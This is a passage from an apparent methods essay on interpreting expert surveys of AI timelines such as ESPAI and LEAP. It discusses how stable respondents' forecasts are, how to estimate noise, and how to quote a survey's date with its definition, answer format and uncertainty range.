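Individual experts may have changed their answers even if the group showed no overall change. If half of them had added 20 years and the other half had subtracted 20, a test for an overall shift could easily have found nothing. Even repeating the same number is ambiguous. An expert who wrote 20 years in 2016 was predicting 2036, and should have written 17 in 2019 if nothing had changed her mind. If she wrote 20 again, either her predicted date had moved to 2039 or "20 years" was just her usual answer.

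LEAP has a larger repeat sample of 264 experts and superforecasters, but they answered a different kind of question. They estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Nine months later, 74% gave a forecast within one point of their earlier one, 15% raised theirs by more than a point, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

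The more people's forecasts varied to begin with, the more impressive 74% is. If the standard deviation between people was 0.6 points, two unrelated forecasts would be within a point of each other 76% of the time. If it was a full point, the figure would be 52%, and 74% would be evidence of consistency. One point is also a big difference on this scale. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%, so at least 15% changed their minds about which level was most likely.

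Even genuinely stable answers are weak evidence of a clear meaning, because Ben could read "every task" as desk work in both surveys and give matching dates. If an expert's date changes, that is only weak evidence that the answer was made up, since AI progressed a lot between the surveys and experts had good reasons to update.

Asking the same experts again after two or three weeks would give an estimate of the noise while limiting the influence of new developments. Suppose the two sets of log answers have a correlation of 0.8, so about 20% of the variance is noise. In the earlier example with two readings, 27% of the variance came from the readings, which would leave about 53% for disagreement about AI. The calculation assumes that people keep the same reading and don't just remember their first number, so it probably understates the noise.

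The remaining check is to ask again with a fuller definition. If the definition says that physical work counts, people like Ben should give later dates, and people who had already included it should barely change theirs. If as many people give earlier dates as later ones, they are probably making up a new answer each time.

### How to quote a published date

Most readers will see only one sentence about a survey, so that sentence has to include the details that affect the date most.

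- **Definition.** Say what the machines must be able to do, and whether the date is for feasibility or adoption. A label such as "AGI" or "human-level AI" isn't enough. Include any condition too, such as LEAP's assumption that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.
- **Answer format.** Say whether respondents gave years or probabilities, or whether the date combines both.
- **Group and time.** The AI Digest used ESPAI's wording for HLMI, and half of its forecasters expected HLMI by 2030. ESPAI's researchers had given 2047 about a year earlier, so the same words can produce very different dates from different people.
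- **Range across wordings.** If a similar question gave a very different date, quote that date as well.

It also helps to give more than the 50% year. Adamczewski recommends quoting the years for a 20% and an 80% chance, so that readers can see the uncertainty. In his shortest version, experts think full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". That is better than a single year, but it combines answers to the questions about tasks and occupations. For HLMI alone, the 20% and 80% years are 2031 and 2110.

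A careful summary of ESPAI's best-known result can still be short: "In late 2023, researchers who had published at leading AI venues gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used them. The date was 2040 when they were asked for years and 2057 when they were asked for probabilities. Other respondents were asked about every occupation instead of every task, and they gave 2116."
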